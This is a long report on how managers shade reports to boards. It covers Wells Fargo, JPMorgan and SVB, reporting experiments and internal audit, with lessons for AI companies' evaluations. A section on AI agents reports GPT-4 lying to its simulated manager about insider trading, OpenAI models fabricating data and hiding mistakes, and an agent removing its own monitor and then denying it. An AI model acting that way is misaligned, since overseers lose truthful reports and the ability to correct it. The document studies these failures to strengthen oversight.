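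On 19 May the committee heard instead that 230 people had been dismissed. That number was accurate, but it covered only one investigation, which had begun in southern California and used a narrow filter. To find staff who had falsified customers' telephone numbers, for example, it looked for at least 50 changes in three months. The total for the two years was 2,522. Directors left believing that the problem involved 200 to 300 people, mostly in southern California.

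This was shading by omission and by choice of measure, and it affected later decisions. In February 2016, when directors set Tolstedt's pay for the previous year, most of them still thought the bank had dismissed about 230 people. The audit committee did not receive accurate totals until May 2016: 1,327 for 2014, slightly more than the earlier count, and 960 for 2015. In September, regulators announced penalties, and the directors learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since the start of 2011.

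Wells Fargo's report concludes that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson kept the numbers from the board, probably because they wanted to deal with the problem in their own way rather than to encourage cheating. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt had refused to be interviewed. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, admitting that a May 2015 memorandum, which she knew examiners would see, had left out the dismissal statistics. The plea makes an innocent dispute about data quality much harder to believe, at least in her case, but it does not show that she was responding to a rival.

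### What Wells Fargo's directors could have noticed

The directors had some clues in their own papers. From at least 2002, the audit committee's quarterly reports included mentions of staff cheating on sales, usually in packs of 50 to 150 pages that grouped it with embezzlement and expense fraud. These mentions couldn't have given any reader a clear picture, but a director could have asked to see the sales cases separately and over time.

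The directors also knew in May 2015 that they had not received what they asked for. Several felt misled, and Hernandez attacked the presentation, yet a year passed before any committee saw the total number of sales dismissals. Internal investigators could have supplied it in a day. The lawyers found that these investigators worked independently of the divisions and did not feel pressure to drop cases, so a reliable source already existed. If the investigators had sent the committee a quarterly count without going through Tolstedt's division, the gap would have been exposed.

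Even the total of 5,300 dismissals should have shocked the board less than it implied. The audit committee's May 2016 figures came to 2,287 dismissals in two years, a rate that would produce about 5,700 in five. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that a firm advising shareholders recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors. The directors' own report accepts that they should have demanded firmer plans and measurements, and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

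### JPMorgan and a limit that began to bind

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the deposits the bank had not lent out. A few of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of them, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the main public account and draws on the bank's emails, recorded calls and internal data. Between January and March 2012, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

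The bank limited such bets partly by value-at-risk. At the 95 per cent level it used for this purpose, value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, it equals 1.645 times their standard deviation, so a portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $60 million would have a value-at-risk of about $99 million. The figure does not show how large the losses beyond that level could be, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of the standard deviation.

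The investment office's value-at-risk limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. In January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the larger one for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. By the end of the month the office had switched to a new value-at-risk model, and its reported figure fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not reduced their positions, and they used the new room under the limit to add to them.

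An employee of the investment office had designed the new model, which ran on spreadsheets into which someone pasted data by hand. JPMorgan's own investigators later found that, when measuring how much a market rate had moved, one spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the designer had intended. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved each measured movement. The investigators thought it had lowered the value-at-risk but could not determine by how much.

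Other measures still showed the danger, but staff explained them away. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One broader measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". By the end of 2012 the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

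### Favourable prices and late news

The traders also understated their losses by choosing favourable prices. Dealers in these contracts quote one price to buy and another to sell, and the London office had normally valued its positions near the midpoint. From late January it increasingly used whichever end of the range made its losses look smaller. On 16 March a junior trader's spreadsheet showed that the office had reported a loss of $161 million for the year so far, when midpoint prices would have given a loss of $593 million.

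The office's valuation checkers accepted any price within the dealers' range, so the figures passed. But the firms on the other side of the contracts used different prices, which led to collateral disputes over hundreds of millions of dollars. JPMorgan's investment bank, which held some of the same contracts, valued them at the midpoint. In July 2012 JPMorgan cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, saying it had lost confidence in the traders' valuations. US prosecutors charged two of the traders, who denied wrongdoing. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2017, so no trial established who had ordered the change or why.

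In January 2013, a committee of JPMorgan's directors reviewing the board's part found that managers had not told the board's Risk Policy Committee about the portfolio's growth and losses, or how serious its breaches were, before newspapers reported on the Whale on 6 April 2012. On 13 April Dimon called the coverage a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion and filed its quarterly accounts. In a 2013 settlement, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers had also failed to tell the board's audit committee what they knew about the valuation problems before that filing.

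JPMorgan said its staff had started work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, because they believed the old one exaggerated the risk and because regulators were changing the capital rules. The bank's internal investigation, led by the executive Michael Cavanagh, blamed poor judgment by the traders, weak supervision and an understaffed risk team. It did not accuse the model's designer of bad faith, but it acknowledged that the wish to end the breach had put pressure on the staff who reviewed the model, and that they may have overlooked flaws as a result.

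That explanation may be largely true, but it doesn't remove the main fault. People who are over a limit will look for errors that overstate their risk, but they have no reason to look for a spreadsheet mistake that understates it. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found a similar pattern at other large banks, which tended to understate value-at-risk more when they were short of capital. Reporting a higher figure would have required them to hold more capital. That is a commercial pressure, but it can affect a bank even when no rival is about to overtake it.

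### One check at each bank

The table compares what the banks reported with what their own records showed.

| Figure | Reported | Also known or available inside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo staff who lost jobs over sales misconduct, 2013–2014 | 230 | 2,522 |
| JPMorgan investment office's average value-at-risk, first quarter of 2012 | $67 million | $129 million, using the old model |
| JPMorgan portfolio's loss, 1 January to 16 March 2012 | $161 million | $593 million, using midpoint prices |

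JPMorgan's directors had less information than Wells Fargo's. The value-at-risk of $67 million looked ordinary, and the bank did not mention in its April results that it had changed the model. A director who also knew that the portfolio had tripled in size would have had an obvious reason to question the figure, but managers had not reported the growth. Continuing to run the old model alongside the new one, and reporting both results whenever the change ended a breach, would by itself have exposed the gap. Directors would have needed no expertise to see that the two models gave different results, $132 million and $66 million, for the same positions.

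The equivalent check for the hidden losses was to compare the traders' prices with those of someone who did not share their interest in the result. The investment bank's prices would have worked. After JPMorgan ordered the London office in May to use midpoints, the collateral disputes largely ended.

### Rules on risk officers and models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already told banks to have their models checked by competent, independent people who did not build or use them and had enough influence to force changes. JPMorgan's reviewers were organisationally separate, which gave them the right to object to the new model but no reason to take their time. They approved it within weeks, while the office was in breach, and left some required improvements for later.

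In 2014 regulators strengthened the rules for large banks. The Federal Reserve required a board-level risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports both to that committee and to the chief executive. The comptroller's office issued standards for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards separated the business units that take risks from an independent risk function and from internal audit. They also gave the head of risk unrestricted access to the board and required the board or its risk committee to approve that person's appointment, removal and pay.

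The comptroller's standards had applied to Wells Fargo's main bank for about six months when the risk committee heard the figure of 230. Loughlin already had direct access to Hernandez, who telephoned and emailed him about sales practices. But access to directors is of limited use to a risk officer who gets his facts from the people he is checking, and Loughlin's information came from the division. In December 2014 he had told Hernandez there was a "good story" on sales practices. He was on holiday when the division prepared the May paper.

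Wells Fargo addressed that weakness in 2016 by moving 4,100 risk employees from the business divisions to the central risk staff, and it planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Its new chief executive, Tim Sloan, said in a statement from Wells Fargo (2017) that management accepted the directors' findings. But in 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk controls, and did not lift the restriction until June 2025.

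Research on banks in the 2008 financial crisis offers some support for independent risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including the risk officer's seniority and pay. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns in the crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. Both studies are observational, so the results may instead reflect that cautious banks were more willing to give risk officers authority.

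### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, nine years after these rules appeared. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March. Federal rules required the bank's parent company to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, but the officer stepped down in April 2022 and a successor did not start for about eight months.

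The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure describes a model change similar to JPMorgan's. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Its risk calculation depended partly on how long customers would keep their deposits, because long-lasting deposits help offset the risk of long-term bonds. In April 2022, managers began assuming that customers would keep their deposits longer. The reported risk fell, although the bank had sold no bonds to reduce it, and the review found that the evidence did not justify the new assumption.

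A chief risk officer might have challenged the change, though the bank had also exceeded its limits when the post was filled. The Federal Reserve's examiners were also slow to act. The failure shows that a bank can comply with most of the 2014 requirements and still let the people subject to a limit decide what counts as staying within it. It does not prove that the requirements are useless, since nobody can count the bank failures they prevented.

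### Applying the lesson to AI thresholds

People bound by a limit should not choose how it is measured. At an AI company, the executives who want to release a model should not decide which tasks count, how many attempts the model gets, or what score crosses the threshold. Someone must still be able to change the tests, because bad ones need replacing and the science moves quickly. JPMorgan's old risk model, for example, may have been too cautious.

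The banks' experience suggests that changing a measure is safer when no model is near the threshold, because no pending decision then depends on the result. If a company can't wait, it can give its governance body the results of both the old and new tests, with the decision each would require. Anthropic's board, which must approve threshold changes like those the company made in 2026, could ask for this comparison before every vote. Reviewers also need enough time and authority to refuse a change, since JPMorgan's reviewers had a formal veto and did not use it.

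AI companies face a difficulty that the banks did not, because their models become too capable for their tests, as Opus 4.6 did at Anthropic. JPMorgan could run its old model indefinitely, but an executive at an AI company could fairly call such a test useless. The directors should still see the old result, because it shows that the model has passed the point at which the company promised, before it had this model to sell, that it would take more care.

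## Experiments on what makes reporters shade and what stops them

Researchers have run small-scale experiments on reporting with students, with factories in India and, more recently, with AI agents, changing one condition and leaving the rest alone. Nobody can do this with a past case like Wells Fargo in 2015, to test whether the directors would have heard the true number of dismissals if sales targets had been lower. Surveys of office workers add some evidence about real reports, but without the same control.

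### Students who told more truth than theory predicts

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that an adviser whose goals differ from the decision-maker's will reveal only a rough range. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested this in three sessions of 28, 32 and 32 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed amount. No two people played each other more than once, so a sender could not build a reputation with a particular receiver.

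The table shows how closely the messages and the receivers' choices tracked the secret number. A correlation of 1 means they tracked it perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated to it.

| Gap between the players' goals | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: observed | Number and choice: predicted | Number and choice: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
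| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the players' goals diverged. But they still carried some information at a gap of 4, when in theory they should have carried none. Cai and Wang found no sign that this extra honesty wore off, even in a session of 31 rounds.

The receivers made poor use of the messages. At a gap of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect about 72 points a round, but the actual average was 66. When the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, and 44 per cent of the time it was 1. On the published frequencies, a receiver who believed that message and chose 5 would earn about 70 points on average, while one who chose 3 would earn about 80. The messages were useful only to someone who corrected for the sender's motive.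 A safety committee would have to correct its managers' risk estimates upwards, because the managers would rather the risk looked small.

Later experiments have mostly repeated this pattern. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025), which reviews 25 years of such experiments, describes senders who exaggerate naively by adding some amount to the truth. A reader who knows roughly how much they add can subtract it.

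It is less clear why people tell so much of the truth. Lafky, Lai and Lim consider two explanations: people prefer honesty, or they don't think far enough ahead to see how lying would benefit them. The second would be worse for boards, because honesty that comes from inexperience probably wouldn't survive years in management, while a dislike of lying might. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found more truth-telling than the theory predicts, this time among Taiwanese participants, but the results came closer to the theory in a simpler version with only three possible numbers. That gives some support to the second explanation, since a simpler game is easier to work out. An executive who has briefed the same directors every quarter for five years has had far more practice than any of these students, so the experiments may overstate how honest managers are.

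### Rivals, prizes and targets

Cai and Wang's senders had no competitors. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders advise one receiver at the same time, and the receiver did not know exactly what either of them wanted. Both senders exaggerated consistently. Their exaggeration grew as the game went on, and communication gradually broke down.

This is some reason to doubt that two advisers will keep each other honest, at least when the listener does not know what each of them hopes to gain. A director who hears from two teams may not know this either. However, Minozzi and Woon's senders competed to influence the same listener, which is different from two companies competing for customers.

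A tournament more closely resembles a race between companies. In *Honesty in Tournaments*, Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014) had pairs of people compete for a prize by reporting their own private die rolls. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce. Dishonesty was greatest when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was largest. AI companies face a similarly large gap if they expect the first to release to take most of the market. But every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it shows the effect of larger stakes without isolating the effect of rivalry.

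Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) varied the type of reward in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* Participants made words from sets of letters and reported their own scores. Some earned money for each word, some for beating other participants and some for reaching a target. Those with a target overclaimed the most. The stakes were small and nobody's job was in danger, but the result fits what happened at Wells Fargo. It also suggests that competition may do less damage than the targets managers set in response to it. For example, a manager who wants to ship before a rival may set an evaluator the target of finishing by Friday.

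### What managers and staff say about their own reports

Software projects offer a rough guide to how often real reports are biased. *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) surveyed 56 project managers about their reports to superiors. The managers said they biased their reports 60 per cent of the time, and the bias was about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Bias did not differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk projects.

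The pessimistic reports show that shading does not always make things look better. A project manager may exaggerate a problem to get more staff, and an evaluation team may also benefit from an alarming result. The survey relies on people's estimates of their own dishonesty, which could be too high or too low. Its sample is small and drawn from one profession, and it cannot show what caused the bias. These reports went to senior managers, so the survey does not directly measure what happens to reports that go on to a board.

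Some bad news never gets into a report. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern they thought important with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Some did not want to damage a relationship, and some thought speaking up would change nothing.

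Forty interviewees are too few to represent a workforce, and asking about silence may have prompted them to remember it. But their reasons for keeping quiet concerned bosses and colleagues, not competing companies, so employees at a monopoly could have given all the same ones. If staff at AI companies keep quiet for similar reasons, reducing competition would not by itself make them speak, although a tight deadline could make anyone who raises a concern more unpopular.

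### The auditors of Gujarat

The most useful experiment for designing a system of checks took place in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant normally chose the auditor and paid the fee.

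Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some readings. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places to find out what honest readings would have been.

Under the usual system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gases, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. An invented reading just under the limit is convenient because it lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

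The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers used random selection to put 233 of them under a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the visit.
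- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not disappear. Auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of plants in the suspicious band for chimney particles, while the engineers found 14 per cent there.

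In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So the new system changed how firms reported, rather than merely attracting more honest auditors. In this market, at least, who hired, paid and checked the auditors affected their reports more than their character did.

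Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was just above. Plants slightly over the limit changed little, and a governance body that gets accurate reports but never delays a release should expect a similar result.

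Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because plants under the new system got all three together. They argue that some parts would do little alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and while plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even if engineers rechecked the readings. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other measures, and reported pollution under the new system then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group. That suggests the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time.

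In Gujarat, auditors competed for clients, and a plant could hire whichever one offered a favourable report at the lowest price. The experiment there is good evidence that competition among auditors can corrupt their reports, though it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending that competition. It also doesn't show what happens when the audited companies are the ones competing.

### What AI evaluation could borrow

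AI companies also choose their outside evaluators and decide what to show them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. Instead, a regulator or a joint body could assign evaluators, and a common fund could pay them. Rechecking should be easier than it was in Gujarat, where chimney emissions varied from day to day. A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so a second team could rerun one in five evaluations on exactly the version the company plans to release.

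A bonus for accuracy would be harder to arrange. Gujarat's engineers used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team might teach them to guess its answer. It would be safer to start with tests that have a clear outcome, such as whether a model broke into a simulated network.

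Random assignment also needs enough evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can run the most sensitive tests of AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients. This would probably suit AI companies, whose systems take time to learn, but it would also give evaluators more time to become friendly with the people they evaluate. The researchers also warn that results could weaken after two years if the engineers doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

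### AI agents that misreport their own work

AI models now help produce the evidence that directors see. Anthropic, for example, has used its own models to review a draft risk report and to rate how much of its research the models lead. If an AI agent runs a test and writes up the result, a false statement can enter the reporting chain before any person has looked at the evidence.

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, showed that an AI model could mislead its manager without being told to. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company that badly needed profits, and gave it an illegal tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then told its simulated manager it had traded for a different reason.

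*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests a wider range of misconduct in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the outcome and one that only states the target. Comparing them helps separate obedience from misconduct that nobody ordered. Among twelve models current at the end of 2025, violation rates ranged from 1.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Nine models fell between 30 and 50 per cent.

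These rates cover many kinds of ethical, legal and safety breaches, so they don't measure how often models falsified results. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The wide spread in the rates is more informative. Competing companies had built models that behaved very differently, so competition between developers evidently does not force every model to cheat.

The models often judged their own conduct unethical when the researchers had them assess it afterwards, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain those cases. But a later assessment does not show what information guided the model when it acted. Shading requires a reporter who knows the report is misleading, so it is hard to say whether an agent's false report counts as shading.

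In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run businesses in a simulated coffee market, including two rival roasters. When told only to maximise profit, no agent colluded with its rival or even sent it a message, and the researchers observed no misconduct. In a second set of trials, they told agents that the board would replace them if they missed a target of either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income, both more than any model had reached without a target. The rival was present in both sets of trials, so comparing them measures the effect of a target and a threat, not of competition. A test of competition would need to remove the rival and keep everything else the same.

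### OpenAI's disclosures

In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports on cases from its own training and internal work alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The reports include two kinds of false reporting. Financial Express reported that in one case, a model could not retrieve the figures for a routine question about earnings in a California county, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested.

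In the other case, several instances of a model in training for the GPT-5.6 series wrote instructions into task summaries to hide mistakes from the user. These summaries carry information to later stages of the same job. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* reports that the concealment included inventing missing historical data without disclosing it. This is worse than one wrong answer because the later work starts from a false record, and a reviewer who reads only the finished product may see nothing odd.

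In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its own monitor during an internal coding job and then told the programmer it had not. The company could not yet explain why its agents behaved this way, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. They may have taken their instructions too far, or they may be inclined to avoid oversight.

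These cases show that agents make false reports outside artificial tests, but not how often. OpenAI chose them because they were informative. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* quotes its criteria, which include new ways for models to evade oversight and behaviour that contradicts a published safety assessment. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need a random sample of the agents' work, including the jobs where nothing went wrong. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI's own argument that decisions about AI should rest on evidence outsiders "can examine for themselves".

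None of the published accounts traces a false statement to competition from a rival company. An agent owns no shares and has no career to protect, and it may misreport because its training rewarded answers that looked complete. Competition could still make the problem worse by leaving staff less time to check an agent's work. Much as in Gujarat, the practical remedy for a board is to have someone compare a sample of the agents' reports with independent logs of what the agents did. A second agent built on the same model would be a poor checker because it may make the same mistakes.

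### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment has tested managers' reports to an AI company's board. The students had no careers at stake, the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator, and the AI agents reported to users or simulated bosses.

A company could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. It would choose half of its evaluations at random and tell the teams and managers in advance that outsiders would rerun those and send the results straight to the directors. Later, someone independent would compare the board papers on both halves with the raw logs. If the papers were more favourable where nobody had expected a rerun, the directors would know roughly how much to discount an unchecked reassurance. The effect of competition would be harder to test, because the company can't randomise when its rivals launch. But it could repeat the experiment for several years and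 see whether the difference between the two halves grew in the weeks before a rival's release.

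## Internal audit and risk officers who report to the board

Most large listed companies have an internal audit team, which usually reports to the board's audit committee. The team traditionally checks financial accounts and the controls around them. An AI company could have a similar team check its capability evaluations and the risk reports that rely on them.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, divides responsibility for risk among three groups, called lines. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product, and they remain responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the risk staff, who advise the first line, monitor risk limits and challenge decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and take no part in operations.

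When risk officers and internal audit both report to the board, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that account. One person cannot credibly do both jobs. At Wells Fargo, the retail division's risk officer reported to the executive whose risks she was monitoring. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs with the decision-makers or with those who challenge them.

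### Schuett's proposal

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should adopt internal audit from other industries instead of inventing their own practice. He found no public evidence that any leading developer had an internal audit team, but said some might have one under another name.

Schuett listed four reasons why a company's capability evaluations might mislead, and suggested a check for each:

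- The company may not test for a capability at all, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask what other developers run.
- Laboratory results may say little about behaviour in use. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would show how far to trust them.
- The people who build a model often test it during training and may play down a bad result. Auditors could sit in on their discussions and challenge them.
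- A capable model may deceive its testers, which auditors with enough technical skill could investigate directly.

He also wanted auditors to receive employees' complaints. An employee who wrote to a team whose job includes hearing complaints would attract less attention than one who wrote to directors, as Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI, and sensitive information would stay inside the company.

Schuett had doubts about his own proposal. Audits annoy busy people and can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over officially independent auditors. He cited studies, none of which covered AI developers, that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That association may arise because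 well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors.

The delay from internal audits is probably a bigger burden on AI companies than the salaries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample plan that allots 100 days to auditing a cyber evaluation, 100 to the filters that block harmful answers and 80 to incident response. If these figures, which are only illustrative, count one person's working days, the three audits would take little more than a year of one employee's time. A company racing a rival would worry much more about audits adding weeks to a launch.

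### Who hires the auditors and what they may see

In Gomez and colleagues' design, the head of audit proposes a plan of work, the board approves it, and the team reports directly to the board. The design does not settle who appoints, pays and dismisses the head of audit. A chief executive with the power to dismiss her would have much the same hold as Gujarat's factories had over the auditors they hired. An AI company's board could insist on approving all three decisions, as the boards of large US national banks must for their heads of risk. But directors who know little about AI might choose someone independent who can't recognise a weak test. They could ask safety staff to assess the candidates' technical skill but make the choice themselves.

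The company must also decide whether to employ its own auditors. Employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may see their work as the company checking itself. An auditor recruited from the safety team might also have to judge a test she designed, unless she first spends some time away from that subject. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows the company less well, needs sensitive material sent outside the company, and may be lenient with a client to which it hopes to sell other services.

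Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. The head of audit could withhold the most sensitive evidence from the specialists and give them only what their task requires. The mix of inside and outside auditors can also change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo relied on outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work inside by 2024.

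Security is hardest to reconcile with independence when auditors ask for technical evidence rather than organisation charts or minutes. Descriptions of safeguards could help someone evade them, and a stolen model could do great harm. But auditors who see only policies can't check whether the company follows them. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures before hackers breached it in 2017, but it had left known software flaws unrepaired.

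A company can reduce the security risk by having auditors work on isolated computers that record their actions and block copying. It can also limit how long they have access and how much they can request. OpenAI used such restrictions when it gave Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still withholds necessary evidence, the auditor can offer only "limited assurance" under professional standards. Directors should ask who withheld the evidence and why.

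### How often auditors look and how directors hear

High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues warn that annual findings can go out of date before the next audit, citing an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. They suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why boards can't rely on a rapid review for early warning. If auditors had begun one when staff first saw agents reach the internet, they would have finished between 7 and 21 July, possibly after the break-in at Hugging Face had begun. A continuous check could have alerted the head of audit whenever a supposedly isolated agent reached the internet. If she had been required to tell directors at once, they could have had weeks to act.

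For ordinary findings, Gomez and colleagues propose a short entry that lists the fault, its possible effect, a recommendation, the managers' response and the person who must fix the fault. In their example, a company deleted records of an incident before anyone could investigate.

Managers should have a chance to correct factual errors before directors read a finding, but they could also use it to soften the finding. The head of audit can guard against this by sending the board her original wording along with the managers' response. Schuett recommends combining reports from different checkers where appropriate, to avoid overwhelming directors. A combined report should still include any disagreement between the auditor and the risk officer, because directors may learn more from it than from the points they agree on.

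### Checking one claim

Suppose the company in the earlier network-test example tells its board that a new model falls below the 50 per cent threshold because it succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. The auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports that claim, not whether the model is safe.

She asks for every run of the test, including abandoned ones. The model succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts in the first run. The team stopped the second after 8 attempts, 5 of them successful, and then made a third, which is the only one in the paper. Across all three runs, the model succeeded in 25 of 48 attempts, or 52 per cent, which is above the threshold.

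The test's change log shows that someone halved the time limit before the third run. There may be a good reason, but even then the officer should not simply combine the runs. If nobody can give a reason, the team probably changed the measure to get a better result.

Even with the same time limit, choosing which run to report could mislead, as it can with leaderboard scores. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent has about a 25 per cent chance of scoring below half in a run of 20 attempts, and about a 58 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three runs.

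The table lists the records she should request and the reporting failure each could reveal.

| Record | What the auditor compares | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs of the reported run | Successes in the logs and in the board paper | False statement |
| All runs, including abandoned ones | Results obtained and results reported | Omission |
| Dates of results, drafts and the vote | When staff and directors each learned the result | Delay |
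| Changes to tasks, time limits and scoring | Results under the old and new rules | Flattering measure |
| Test schedule and a digital fingerprint of each model | Tests required and tests run; model tested and model released | Test never run, or run on an earlier version |
| Dissenting notes and messages | Staff doubts and the wording of the paper | Omission, or a false claim that staff agreed |

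A digital fingerprint is a short code that is computed from a model's files and changes if anyone alters them. The auditor can use it to confirm, without taking a copy of the model, that the company tested the version it plans to release. Most of the other checks don't require a copy either, so a company can't use the risk of theft as a general excuse for refusing them.

The list of runs may be incomplete, so the officer should interview the testers privately and compare the list with records of computer use, which would still show a run that someone had deleted from the list. If these checks don't change the evidence, she should report that it does not support the claim and give the directors all three results before they vote.

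### What companies have committed to

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks and gave separate scores for reporting, internal audit, risk officers and board committees. A company scores 0 per cent for a practice its framework does not mention, 50 per cent for a partial version with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one.

| Company | Risk reports to senior managers and the board | Internal audit of AI risk | Executive risk officer | Board committee on risk |
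|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
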